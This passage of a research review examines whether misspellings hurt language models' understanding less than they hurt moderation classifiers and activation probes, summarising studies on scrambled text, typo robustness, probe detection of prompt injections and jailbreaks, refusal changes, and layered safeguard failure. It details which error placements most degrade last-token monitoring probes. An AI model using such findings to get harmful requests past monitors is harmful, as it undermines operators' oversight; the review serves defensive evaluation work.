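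This noise is far heavier than typing errors. With one insertion per character, half of the text is noise, whereas one typo in every ten words affects roughly one character in sixty. The hidden characters never belong in an English word, and all the original letters remain in order, so a model that learns to skip the insertions has the complete text. A typo, by contrast, often removes a letter or replaces it with another ordinary letter, and nothing marks the replacement as wrong. Zhuo and colleagues did not test missing or replaced letters, and they name this as a limitation.

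One of their variations comes closer to a typing error. When they inserted the letter "A" instead of an invisible character, the accuracy of Qwen3-30B fell to 3.2%, lower than with two "A"s per character. The tokeniser had merged many of the inserted letters with their neighbours into misleading tokens. When they forced every character into its own token, the anomaly disappeared. An extra letter in an ordinary typo can merge with its neighbours in the same way, but it affects only one word.

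The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. Without reasoning first, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the problems with one insertion per character. It solved 66.0% when the prompt told it to remove the meaningless characters, and 78.8% when the prompt included one worked example. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 10.0% to 50.8% with an example. The text and the models were the same in each case, so some of the accuracy was lost because the models didn't try the right approach.

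The noise was harder to handle when irrelevant background sentences were added before each problem to make the text longer. The longest background barely affected Qwen3-30B on clean text, but it reduced the model's accuracy from 43.4% to 5.2% when the text had one insertion per character.

### Recovering a word from its letters

A model can recover a damaged word from the letters that remain or from the words around it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) varied the two independently in *Word Form Matters*. They took 7,556 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and chose target words of at least ten letters that the tokeniser normally keeps whole. They scrambled none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the letters between the first and the last. With half of them scrambled, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". They also replaced between none and all of the other words with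 blanks, which gave 25 combinations.

They ran three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, and compared two sets of activations at each layer. One set, *a*, belongs to the intact word, and the other, *b*, to the last fragment of the scrambled word. Their score is the cosine similarity of the two:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

It is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

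At the start of processing, the scrambled word bore no resemblance to the original, but the similarity rose from layer to layer. By the last layer, words with a quarter of their inner letters scrambled had recovered almost completely, while fully scrambled words reached a similarity of only about 0.5. Blanking out the surrounding words made almost no difference. Similarity dropped slightly for lightly scrambled words when no context remained, and it was nearly identical with and without context for fully scrambled words.

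The score seems to reflect how the model reads the word. The researchers compared it with the model's predictions of what comes next. When one version of a word was much more scrambled than another, the version with the lower similarity nearly always changed those predictions more.

Wang and colleagues also looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information from one token to another. In the smallest model, three heads in the last layer concentrated on the fragments of the scrambled word, no matter how scrambled it was. In the 3-billion model, the overall pattern of attention stayed the same when no context remained. They conclude that people rely more on context as a word becomes harder to read, whereas these models follow a fairly fixed routine based on the letters.

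That conclusion probably understates the role of context. Few other words resemble a word of ten letters or more, so its letters are usually enough to identify it. Llama models also read from left to right, so the activations at a word cannot draw on later words. In "the doctro will see you now", the words after "doctro" cannot affect the activations at "doctro", but they can help the model when it works out its answer. Tsuji and colleagues tested answers as well as activations, and found signs that models use both the letters and the sentence.

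In the largest model, unlike the other two, similarity for heavily scrambled words rose and then declined in the later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger model may treat such a word as an unrelated one instead of matching it to the original. They did not test whether this made the model's answers worse.

### Words that only context can separate

Some scrambled words have more than one solution. Take the sentence "I got the signed form from the clinic on Monday." With the inner letters rearranged, it could become:

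"I got the singed from form the cilnic on Mnoday."

A reader can work out "cilnic" and "Mnoday" from the letters alone, because no other common English word has the same first letter, last letter and inner letters. The letters don't reveal that "from" and "form" have been swapped, because both are correctly spelled words, and a typical tokeniser would give each a single token rather than break it into fragments that could indicate an error. A reader can use grammar to correct the swap, since "the singed" needs a noun after it and "the clinic" needs a preposition before it. "Singed" is harder, since a form can be burnt as well as signed. A reader chooses "signed" because people collect signed forms from clinics more often than burnt ones.

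In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) measured how common such pairs are in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Typoglycemia is a popular name for people's ability to read words with scrambled inner letters. Of the about 1.09 million distinct words in the corpus, only 1,372, or about 0.12%, turn into another word in the corpus when their inner letters are rearranged.

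That percentage counts every word once, however often people use it, but the 1,372 words include common ones such as "from", "could" and "there". Each occurs 1,828 times on average, or about 2.5 million times in total, in a corpus of roughly 100 million words. About one word in 40 in ordinary English can therefore be confused in this way, and the reader needs context to resolve it.

BERT can usually identify the intended word from context. Sperduti and Moreo hid the ambiguous word in 2.55 million sentences and checked which of the possible words BERT ranked as the best fit. BERT chose correctly 96.6% of the time. It was right in 99.7% of the cases where the answer was "form" and 99.9% of those where it was "cloud", although "from" and "could" are much more common, so it was not just choosing the more frequent word. It did badly when both words suited similar sentences. When the answer was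 "spectre" and the alternative was "sceptre", it did worse than chance, choosing correctly only 39.1% of the time.

The task was easier than reading a scrambled message, because the rest of each sentence was spelled correctly and BERT only had to choose from a short list. The result shows that most sentences contain enough information to tell "form" from "from", which is more a fact about English than about language models. Models don't always use that information, and several failed to when Altıntaş and colleagues asked them about the days in a "weak".

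Sperduti and Moreo also trained three small versions of BERT from scratch, one on normal Wikipedia text, one on text with the inner letters of each longer word sorted alphabetically, and one on text with all the letters of those words sorted. Their average scores on GLUE, a set of language tests, were 0.712, 0.675 and 0.694. With four times as much training, the version with sorted inner letters reached 0.709, while the version with fully sorted letters did not improve. Scrambled text apparently keeps most of what a model needs, at least when the first and last letters stay in place. But sorting always turns "doctor" into "dcootr", so a model can learn the new form like any other word, whereas typos vary and a particular one may not appear in the model's training text.

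### The cost of realistic typos

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, present the strongest evidence that typos reduce performance. They wrote a program that imitates typing errors on the keyboards of 12 languages. It replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters typed with different hands. It alters longer words more often and never changes a word's first letter or any number, including number words such as "three". On average, people judged 10.0 of 15 English sentences with these errors to look natural, compared with 4.8 for a simpler program that ignored the keyboard.

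The team tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, at 10, 40 and 70 typos per 100 words. Half were base models and half were versions tuned to follow instructions. Tuning raised the scores, but neither tuning nor more worked examples made the models more resistant to typos.

#### By task

Typos lowered scores the least, in percentage points, on XNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The Qwen3 models scored almost the same with 10% typos as with none. On multiple-choice questions about a passage, they fell from just over 50% to about 45%. Arithmetic scores fell the most. The tuned Gemma 3 models dropped from around 48% to 33% with 40% typos.

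Zhao and colleagues conclude that models tolerate typos better in classification than in reasoning, though this depends partly on how the loss is measured. If they are right, the filter in front of a chatbot might cope better than the chatbot, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Guessing on XNLI, a classification test, gets a third of the answers right. One 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 55.8% with 10% typos and 43.2% with 70%, so its lead over guessing shrank from 22.5 to 9.9 points, a loss of 56%. On arithmetic, where guesses are almost never right, the same model fell from 53.8% to 38.8%, a loss of 28%. By this measure, heavy typos damaged its classification more than its arithmetic.

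The source of the typos also affected accuracy. At the 70% rate, the same Gemma model solved 38.8% of the arithmetic problems with the imitated typing errors but only 12.0% with errors from the simpler program. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have already seen realistic typos in their training text. If the simpler program altered number words, that may also explain part of the gap. The model solved 16.4% with errors from Wikipedia's editing history. However, some of those edits replace a word with one with a different meaning, which no reader could undo.

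Some of the drop in arithmetic scores may also have little to do with reading. The team limited these answers to 200 tokens, so a model that wrote a longer solution because of the typos could be cut off before it reached the result.

#### By model size

The table shows how much of their clean score the tuned models lost at the 10% rate, averaged over all tasks and languages.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
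|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

In two families, the largest model lost less than half as much accuracy as the smallest. In the Qwen3 family, size made no consistent difference on these tasks, although the larger models held up better on AIME, a competition mathematics test. *LANTERN* (2026), another comparison of open models, found no clear link between size and resistance to typos. On a test of multi-step reasoning, Phi-4 had the largest drop, 9.8%, while a Llama model with 1 billion parameters improved slightly. Typos are unlikely to make a question easier, so the improvement was probably due to chance. A small model that mostly guesses on a difficult test also has little accuracy to lose, so it can look robust.

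#### By language

These are the losses at the 10% rate in the eight languages with enough data to compare. A negative figure means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma 3 | OLMo 2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| German | 1.5% | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| French | 2.8% | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 15.8% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 6.9% | 5.5% |
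| Hindi | 9.4% | 8.6% | 10.0% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 5.9% | 17.5% |

English was among the most robust languages for Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. Zhao and colleagues report the same for Qwen3, but it lost more in English than in German, French or Russian. Hindi had losses of 8.6% or more in all three model families. The languages did not all have the same tests. Greek's small losses may be misleading because Greek had no arithmetic test, and arithmetic was the task on which typos did the most damage.

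#### Compared with the loss of detection

In the tests by Bassani and Sanchez, 11 moderation classifiers lost 15% of their average detection rate when the text contained mixed errors. Most of the losses in the tables above are smaller, but those tests also used fewer typos. A typo in every keyword of "Can the doctor see me on Monday?" affects two words out of seven, or 29%, which lies between the 10% and 40% rates. At the 40% rate, language models lost almost a third of their accuracy in arithmetic, a larger drop than in the classifiers' detection rate. If accuracy on such problems were a good measure of comprehension, these figures would be evidence against the hypothesis.

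### From GPT-4 to newer models

The best-known evidence that language models can read damaged text comes from *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023). Cao, Kojima and colleagues scrambled all the letters of every word, including the first and last, in sentences from recent news, then asked models to write out the original. They measured success by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that separate two texts. GPT-4's reconstructions removed over 95% of the distance between the scrambled sentence and the original. Other models of the time did well only when the first and last letters stayed in place.

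GPT-4 could also answer questions about the scrambled sentences. Cao and colleagues calculated how much of the benefit of having the evidence survived the scrambling:

(accuracy with scrambled text − accuracy with random letters) / (accuracy with clean text − accuracy with random letters)

The result for GPT-4 was 87.8%. When the researchers scrambled algebra word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%.

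Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, searched for the typos that would do the most damage. Four of these reduced Mistral-7B's average score on three reasoning tests from 50.1% to 38.2%, while four random typos reduced it only to 47.5%. Random typos lowered Vicuna-33B's average score by 0.6 points, and typos chosen to mislead Mistral-7B lowered it by 9.7. As in the *Adv-BERT* experiment, where a typo occurred mattered more than whether there was one. Many of the chosen edits were extra spaces rather than misspellings, so the figures do not measure the effect of misspellings alone.

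The same typos had less effect on GPT-4. With eight edits per question, its score on GSM8K fell from 88% to 81%, while the older ChatGPT model's fell from 72% to 58%. A seven-point drop is not negligible, though Gan and colleagues concluded that typos have a negligible influence on a model with human-level comprehension. They had also chosen the typos to mislead Mistral-7B, not GPT-4, and tested only 100 questions from each collection.

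Typos still lower the scores of newer models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4's average over four tests fell from 90.8% to 81.5% when one word in ten had a neighbouring-key error, and from 90.5% to 75.8% when the model reasoned at length before answering. The older GPT-4o lost 8.0 points, so newer models are not clearly better at handling typos. Damaged numbers account for much of the loss on arithmetic, and if a typo changed a digit, even a perfect reader would have answered wrongly. GPT-5.4 appears to be the newest frontier model with published results on ordinary typos, and there is little basis for assuming later models do better or worse.

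### Three meanings of "understands"

GPT-4 could reconstruct sentences in which every word was scrambled, while GPT-5.4 lost about a tenth of its accuracy to one typo in ten words. These results are compatible because "understanding" a misspelled prompt can mean three different things. Given "Can the doctro see me on Mondya?", a model may be able to correct the spelling, recognise that the person wants an appointment, or book it for the right day.

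**Recovering the words.** Cao and colleagues tested whether models could recover the original sentence by asking them for it. Wang and colleagues used their similarity score to test for recovery inside the model. Strong models do very well at this when asked, but may not attempt it otherwise. Zhuo and colleagues sorted Qwen3-30B's answers to problems with one inserted character per original character. The model wrote out a correct clean version in 22.4% of cases, a faulty one in 44.9%, and none in the rest. It solved 93% of the problems it had copied correctly, about the same as in clean text, compared with 28% of those with a faulty copy and 33% of those with no copy. Easier problems may be easier to copy and to solve, but the figures suggest that most of the wrong answers began with misread words.

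A model can grasp a request without recovering every word. For example, "see me" is a strong hint even if the model can't interpret "doctro". This sense of reading is the closest to intent preservation, and few studies test it. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) describes a test in which 41 open models had to identify the purpose of 500 short commands to a digital assistant. Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean text, typos did more damage than missing punctuation, lower-case letters or words in the wrong order, and the damage varied more between models. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean commands, 71.8%, but it lost nearly nine times as many percentage points to typos as Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of similar size. An operator therefore can't infer from a model's general ability how well it will grasp misspelled requests.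 The test used a single random set of typos, so the exact ratio could change with another set.

Most of the accuracy figures from Zhao, Gan, Zhu and their colleagues measure whether a model **answers as well as before**. This is the most demanding of the three measures, because one misread word can spoil an answer even if the model has understood everything else. A model that misses the word "half" in an arithmetic problem still tries to work out a total, but gets it wrong. Accuracy on such problems therefore probably exaggerates how often a model fails to understand a request, and the loss of almost a third in arithmetic is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it first appears.

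How much it exaggerates depends on the request. A model that misreads several words may still give a good general explanation, but it may get an exact quantity wrong. None of these studies measured all three kinds of understanding on the same prompts, and none used prompts that a moderation classifier is supposed to flag.

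## Studies that measure detection and understanding on the same prompts

The tests described so far measured detection on one set of prompts and comprehension on another. A study can avoid this mismatch by giving the same misspelled prompts to both a moderation classifier and a language model.

### What pairing adds

A paired study compares each misspelled prompt with its clean version. *perturber* (2026), a program that makes small edits to prompts, also has a setting that returns the text unchanged. Researchers can use this control, which *HateCheck* lacked, to separate the effect of an edit from how a model handles the prompt in general.

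Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect because researchers can use McNemar's test, as Young did with guard models. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares languages instead of spellings, applies the test to each model's refusals of the same 100 prompts in English and Somali.

To count the prompts that the classifier misses but the language model understands, a researcher also has to compare the two results for each prompt.

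A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran a model with 7 billion parameters twice on the same harmful prompts, with settings that should always select the most likely next token. The two runs gave identical responses to 63% of the prompts in one set and 55% in another. The share of unsafe answers to the first set was 3.0% in one run and 3.9% in the other. A study of misspellings therefore needs to run the correctly spelled prompts twice, to measure how often answers change without any change in spelling.

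### How often the models understood

*Latent Undertow* comes closest to a fully paired study. David, Fomin and LeVi, of the AI security company Zenity, made two misspelled versions of each prompt. They tested whether language models still understood the prompts and whether a probe still detected the malicious ones.

The version with light errors contains up to five small slips, which change 3.3 characters on average:

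- a neighbouring-key typo in the last word
- another typo in a word at least three places earlier
- a full stop instead of a question mark
- a capital letter just before the final punctuation
- a missing or extra full stop at the end

The version with heavy errors has a neighbouring-key typo in every second word. "Can the doctor see me on Monday?" might become "Can the dictor see me on MondsY." with light errors and "Can thr doctor sre me om Monday?" with heavy ones. Only two of the five light errors are misspellings, so the results for light errors do not measure misspelling alone.

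To test comprehension, the team gave three small open models all three versions of 50 harmless and 50 harmful prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared the answers and judged whether each model had interpreted the misspelled prompt as the same request as the clean one. Claude refused to judge one harmful prompt, which left 594 pairs of answers. It judged that the models had interpreted the request the same way in 94.6% of them.

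| Model | Light errors, harmless | Light errors, harmful | Heavy errors, harmless | Heavy errors, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 98% | 84% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 98% | 90% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 100% | 96% | 94% | 86% |

Across the three models, intent preservation was 98.7% with light errors and 90.6% with heavy ones. When asked for the capital of "Crance", Llama replied that the user probably meant France and named Paris.

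The judge also found the two answers equivalent in content, depth and willingness to help in 88% of the pairs with light errors and 66% of those with heavy errors. Misspellings therefore changed the answers much more often than they changed how the model interpreted the request. This supports the view that the accuracy tests in the previous section exaggerate how often a model fails to understand a request.

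The judge had to infer comprehension from the answers, which is difficult when a model refuses. A model could refuse after recognising a single alarming word, and a one-sentence refusal would give the judge little sign that the model had misread the rest of the request. This may partly explain why Llama apparently understood 98% of the harmful prompts with heavy errors but only 84% of the harmless ones. The paper does not report checking the judge's decisions against human judgments.

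### How much the probe missed

For the detection test, the team used a much larger collection of 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets. About a third of the messages are malicious. Most of these are prompt injections, which try to override the instructions a model has from its developer or user, and the rest include jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests and scams. The 100 prompts in the comprehension test came from datasets among these 29, but the team did not match the two results prompt by prompt.

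The probe was a linear classifier that read Llama 3.1 8B's final layer at the last token of the user's message. The team trained it on clean text and tested it on messages outside its training data, first clean and then with light errors.

| Measure | Clean | Light errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at a 1% false alarm rate | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Detection at a 5% false alarm rate | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Chance that a malicious message scores above a harmless one | 99.8% | 99.3% |

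At a 1% false alarm rate, the share of malicious messages that the probe missed rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. AUC, a common summary of a classifier's performance, barely changed (last row of the table). Reporting only AUC would have hidden most of the problem, because the probe's performance fell most at the low false alarm rates that operators need.

The researchers set the threshold separately for clean and misspelled text, so both detection rates in each row are measured at the same false alarm rate. Adjusting the threshold therefore cannot restore this probe's original performance, because light errors make the scores of malicious and harmless messages overlap more. Bassani and Sanchez's study, which used yes-or-no labels, left open whether such an adjustment would work.

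Most scores hardly moved. The median change for malicious messages was zero, but one in twenty lost at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average loss of detection therefore comes from a minority of messages whose scores fell sharply. The scores of harmless messages tended to rise, and one in twenty gained at least 0.185.

These figures come from one probe design on one small model. *Latent Undertow* also cites an experiment in which Yu and colleagues altered characters in the harmful keywords of prompts. Their probes' accuracy fell from about 95% to about 80% across four other open models. The weakness is therefore less likely to be specific to Llama 3.1, although the researchers chose which words to alter.

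### Why the reading position matters

The activations at each token form a vector, which has a length and a direction. To measure how a typo changes this vector, the team replaced a letter with its keyboard neighbour in 100 harmless prompts. At the misspelled token, the vector's direction changed by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and layer, while its length stayed almost the same. For comparison, the vectors at the end of two unrelated prompts differed in direction by an average of 34.6 degrees.

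The change fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens after the typo. The same pattern appeared in Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. Each later token represents its own word and draws on many earlier ones, so one damaged word presumably has little influence on it.

A little geometry shows what this means for a linear probe with learned weights *w*. If an arrow of length *R* turns by an angle θ without changing length, its tip moves a distance of

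2*R* sin(θ/2),

and the probe's score, before its conversion into a probability, can change by at most that distance times the length of *w*. A turn of 45 degrees moves the tip by 0.77*R*. With a typo ten tokens before the end of the message, the team measured an average turn of only 4.7 degrees at the last token, which moves the tip by 0.08*R*. The largest possible change in the score is therefore about nine times smaller.

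An error close to the reading position can matter more than a worse one further away. Replacing the final question mark with a full stop turned the arrow at the last token by 7.9 degrees, more than the typo ten tokens earlier did. Using a slash instead turned the arrow by 26.4 degrees. Adding a second typo 15 or 25 tokens after the first made the combined effect from that point on almost twice that of a single typo.

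The measurements at the misspelled token used only typos that leave the number of tokens unchanged, so they do not cover misspellings that split a word into extra tokens, as "doctro" does. The errors in the probe test could either leave the number of tokens unchanged or increase it, and the researchers did not measure the two effects separately.

If the reading position is the main problem, a more powerful probe in the same position should do no better. The team tested this with a small neural network, which can learn more complicated patterns than a linear probe. At the last token, the network lost 12.5 percentage points of detection to light errors, about the same as the linear probe's 12.0. Reading more tokens made a large difference. The table shows how many percentage points of detection each probe lost at a 1% false alarm rate.

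| Probe | Part of the message it reads | Light errors | Heavy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear | Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network | Average of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention | All tokens, with learned weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax | Highest-scoring tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Light errors reduced the last-token probe's detection more than heavy ones did. The light errors fall mostly in the last word and the final punctuation, just before the point where the probe reads, while the heavy errors are spread through the message and leave the final punctuation unchanged. The number of typos in a prompt is therefore a poor predictor of how much they affect this kind of probe.

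Averaging over the whole message worked best against light errors, because a few damaged tokens barely change the average. It gives no protection when half of the words are wrong, and it worked worst against heavy errors. The attention and MultiMax probes performed better on both because they can give more weight to the tokens that still carry useful information.

In these tests, only probes that read enough of the message withstood misspellings as expected. When a typo is in the last word, almost no text follows in which its effect can fade before a last-token probe reads the model's activations.

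### Two remedies for a last-token probe

An operator could switch to a probe that reads the whole message, but the researchers also tried two ways of keeping the existing design. In the first, they trained the probe on messages with random combinations of one to four errors. In the second, they added a short, fixed text after the user's message and trained the probe to read at the end of that text, where the effect of earlier errors has faded.

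In the second method, the software appends a suffix of about 30 tokens to the user's message. The model processes only the suffix, reusing its stored results for the message, and the probe reads the activations at the suffix's last token. The software then removes the suffix from the model's memory, and the model answers the original message as usual.

| Method | Detection, clean | Detection, light errors |
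|---|---|---|
| Original last-token probe | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Trained on messages with errors | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Reads after a fixed suffix | 99.26% | 98.65% |

Training on errors recovered about 70% of the lost detection. With the suffix, light errors reduced detection by only 0.6 percentage points. Unlike the suffix, training requires predicting which errors users will make, because it depends on examples that resemble them.

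Distance from the errors is only part of the explanation. The remaining rotation in the activations was about twice as large when the team placed the same suffix inside the user's message as when they put it in a separate system message, which developers use for instructions. The extra computing time was under 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

The suffix worked less well on unfamiliar data, where it helped the probe recognise more attacks but did not make it more resistant to typos. In a harder test, the researchers left out one dataset at a time, trained the probe on the rest and tested it on the omitted one. Seven datasets contained both malicious and harmless messages, which allowed the researchers to set a 1% false alarm rate. On these, the original probe detected an average of 38.9% of malicious messages in clean text and 35.4% in text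 with light errors. With the suffix, it detected 47.2% in clean text, but light errors lowered that by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 without the suffix.

The small average loss on unfamiliar data is partly misleading, because the original probe detected almost nothing in two of the seven datasets and typing errors could hardly make it worse. In the two where it detected more than 80% of malicious messages, light typing errors reduced detection by 8 and 11 percentage points, nearly as much as in the main test. An operator would have to improve the probe's performance on unfamiliar attacks before the loss from typing errors became the main concern.

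In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed up on the wording of the suffix by testing three models on datasets not used to train the probe. A suffix that asked the model to classify the message raised the AUC by 3 to 4 points for Llama and Gemma, but by less than 1 point for Qwen. A neutral suffix that only asked the model to read carefully had little effect on average, but it reduced Llama's AUC on one dataset from 83% to 63%. David and Fomin did not retest resistance to typos and rely on the earlier paper for that result.

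Zenity has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses in AI monitoring and offering cheap ways to fix them. The team has published its code, which makes the results easier to check, and its report includes the poor detection rates on unfamiliar data.

### Whether misspellings change refusals

A model that understands a harmful request can still refuse it. The comprehension test in *Latent Undertow* included 294 pairs of answers to clean and misspelled versions of harmful prompts. The model's decision to answer or refuse changed in 27 pairs (9.2%). In 12 of these, it answered the clean prompt and refused the misspelled one, and in the other 15 it did the opposite.

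If misspellings had no overall effect on refusals, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 15 would occur by chance about 70% of the time. The figures therefore give no evidence that misspellings make these models more likely to answer harmful requests on average. The team did not run the clean prompts twice, so some of the flips may come from the kind of variation that Latif and colleagues found between identical runs.

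Heavy errors caused most of the flips, at published rates of 20% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 8% for Qwen3, or about 22 pairs in total. Only 15 pairs overall flipped towards an answer, so these rates apparently include flips in both directions, and light errors caused only about five flips. Some flips were partial. In one case, Llama refused the clean request outright, but after refusing the misspelled version, it gave general background information.

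The lack of an average effect is less reassuring if someone can try several versions of a prompt, because flips towards refusal then do not cancel out flips towards compliance.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, June 2024) measured refusals on a larger set of prompts, with 440 unsafe requests spread evenly across 44 categories. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite each request with misspellings and gave both versions to eight models. The table shows the share of requests each model fulfilled. The last column is in percentage points.

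| Model | Clean | Change with misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +1 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | +12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −2 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | +2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | +1 |

The average increase was 3.4 points. If the two versions are treated as separate samples of 440 prompts, a difference has to exceed roughly 6 points to be distinguishable from chance, and only the increases for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B do. A paired analysis could detect smaller effects, but it needs the results for each prompt. Some of the benchmark's other rewordings had much larger effects, with several persuasive styles raising GPT-4o's rate by 60 points or more.

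These results are also evidence about comprehension, because the researchers judged every answer against the clean request. If a model misread a prompt and answered a different question, the request would not count as fulfilled. Mistral 7B fulfilled 67% of the clean requests, 69% of the misspelled ones and almost none of those encoded in ways it could not read. The misspellings therefore can't have made many of the requests unreadable, at least for the models that fulfil most of them.

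The judge in this study was a fine-tuned Mistral model. Its agreement with human judges was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Pairs of human judges averaged about 0.9. GPT-4's imitation of bad spelling may differ from real typing, and the rewriting could also have changed the wording of some requests.

Latif and colleagues repeated the benchmark with newer models but grouped misspellings with five other writing styles, such as slang and questions. GPT-5.5 fulfilled 17.0% of the original requests and an average of 19.3% across the six styles. The figures were 18.2% and 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, and 23.2% and 23.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5's highest rate in any style was 26.1%, for slang, so misspellings raised its rate by at most about 9 points. Misspellings could have had a larger effect on the two Claude models than the change in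 their averages if other styles lowered their rates.

### From a missed prompt to a harmful answer

For a misspelled request to produce a harmful answer, the input filter must miss it, the language model must understand it, the model must answer instead of refusing, and the output check must miss the answer. The probability of all four is

P(filter misses) × P(model understands) × P(model answers) × P(output check misses),

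where each probability after the first applies only to the prompts that have made it through the earlier steps.

The following example uses invented rates for 1,000 harmful prompts and assumes that the steps are independent. The refusal rate does not change with spelling, in line with the roughly even split of refusal flips. The output check's rate does not change either, because the model usually answers in standard spelling.

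| Step | Clean rate | Clean prompts left | Misspelled rate | Misspelled prompts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter misses | 10% | 100 | 20% | 200 |
| Model understands | 100% | 100 | 95% | 190 |
| Model answers | 20% | 20 | 20% | 38 |
| Output check misses | 50% | 10 | 50% | 19 |

Misspellings raise the number of harmful answers from 10 to 19. The filter's detection rate falls only from 90% to 80%, but this doubles the number of harmful prompts that reach the model. The model's comprehension would have to fall to 50% to keep the number of harmful answers at 10. Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rate rose from 1% to 8% with mixed errors, and comprehension would have to fall to 12.5% to offset that increase. When a filter is very accurate on clean text, a small loss of detection can outweigh a much larger loss of comprehension.

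#### When the same prompts defeat several safeguards

In practice, the steps are unlikely to be independent, because some requests are worded so subtly that the filter, the model's refusal and the output check all tend to fail on them. Suppose the model answers 20% of all prompts but 50% of the clean prompts that get past the filter, and the output check misses 50% of all answers but 80% of the answers to those clean prompts. Of the 100 clean prompts that the filter misses, 50 now get an answer and 40 produce a harmful answer that reaches the user. This is four times as many as before, although each safeguard has the same average failure rate.

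The effect of misspellings then depends on which extra prompts the filter misses. If the extra 100 prompts are as subtle as the first 100, harmful answers rise from 40 to 76, almost the same proportional increase as before.

The extra prompts might instead resemble those the filter normally catches. Without the filter, the 1,000 clean prompts would lead to 200 answers, and the output check would miss 100 of them. Forty of those 100 answers come from prompts the filter misses, so the other 60 come from the 900 prompts it catches, a rate of about 7%. At that rate, and with 5% of prompts misread, the extra 100 prompts add only about 6 harmful answers to the 38 from the original 100, for a total of about 44.

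| Assumption | Harmful answers, clean | Harmful answers, misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Steps are independent | 10 | 19 |
| Safeguards fail together, and the extra missed prompts are subtle | 40 | 76 |
| Safeguards fail together, but the extra missed prompts are ordinary | 40 | 44 |

The filter's misses double in every row, but harmful answers increase by between 10% and 90%. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record what happens to each prompt at every step. Jordan (2026) did part of this in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, which tested commercial models and logged blocks by the provider's classifiers separately from refusals by the model.

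#### What the published figures imply

*Latent Undertow* covers the first two steps. At the rates in its main test, the probe would miss 26 of 1,000 malicious messages in clean text and 146 of 1,000 with light errors. Llama understood 48 of the 49 harmful prompts with light errors, so it would misread about 20 in 1,000. Even if all 20 were among the 146 the probe missed, Llama would still understand the other 126, almost five times the 26 missed in clean text.

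Because the sample has only 49 prompts, the true rate of misreading could be as high as 10.7%. Even at that rate, at least 39 messages would be both missed by the probe and understood by Llama, compared with 26 in clean text. For this probe on familiar kinds of data, light errors therefore seem to reduce detection more than comprehension, as the hypothesis predicts. The estimate assumes that Llama understands misspelled prompt injections, which make up most of the probe's malicious messages, about as well as the direct requests in the comprehension test. It does not show how many of the missed messages Llama would have refused.

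## Misspellings in real use, and what they say about intent

In the tests described so far, researchers or their software added the misspellings. How often chatbot users misspell words themselves determines how much misspelled text a moderation classifier has to handle on an ordinary day, and whether an operator can treat a misspelling as a sign of an attempted jailbreak.

### How often people misspell their prompts

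Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, report that over 40% of real inputs to a chatbot contain noise. They had GPT-4 examine 500 user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations people shared online. The figure combines typing errors, grammatical mistakes and material unrelated to the main request, so a correctly spelled message with one irrelevant sentence counts towards it. The share of messages with a misspelling can't be higher than this total and is probably well below it.

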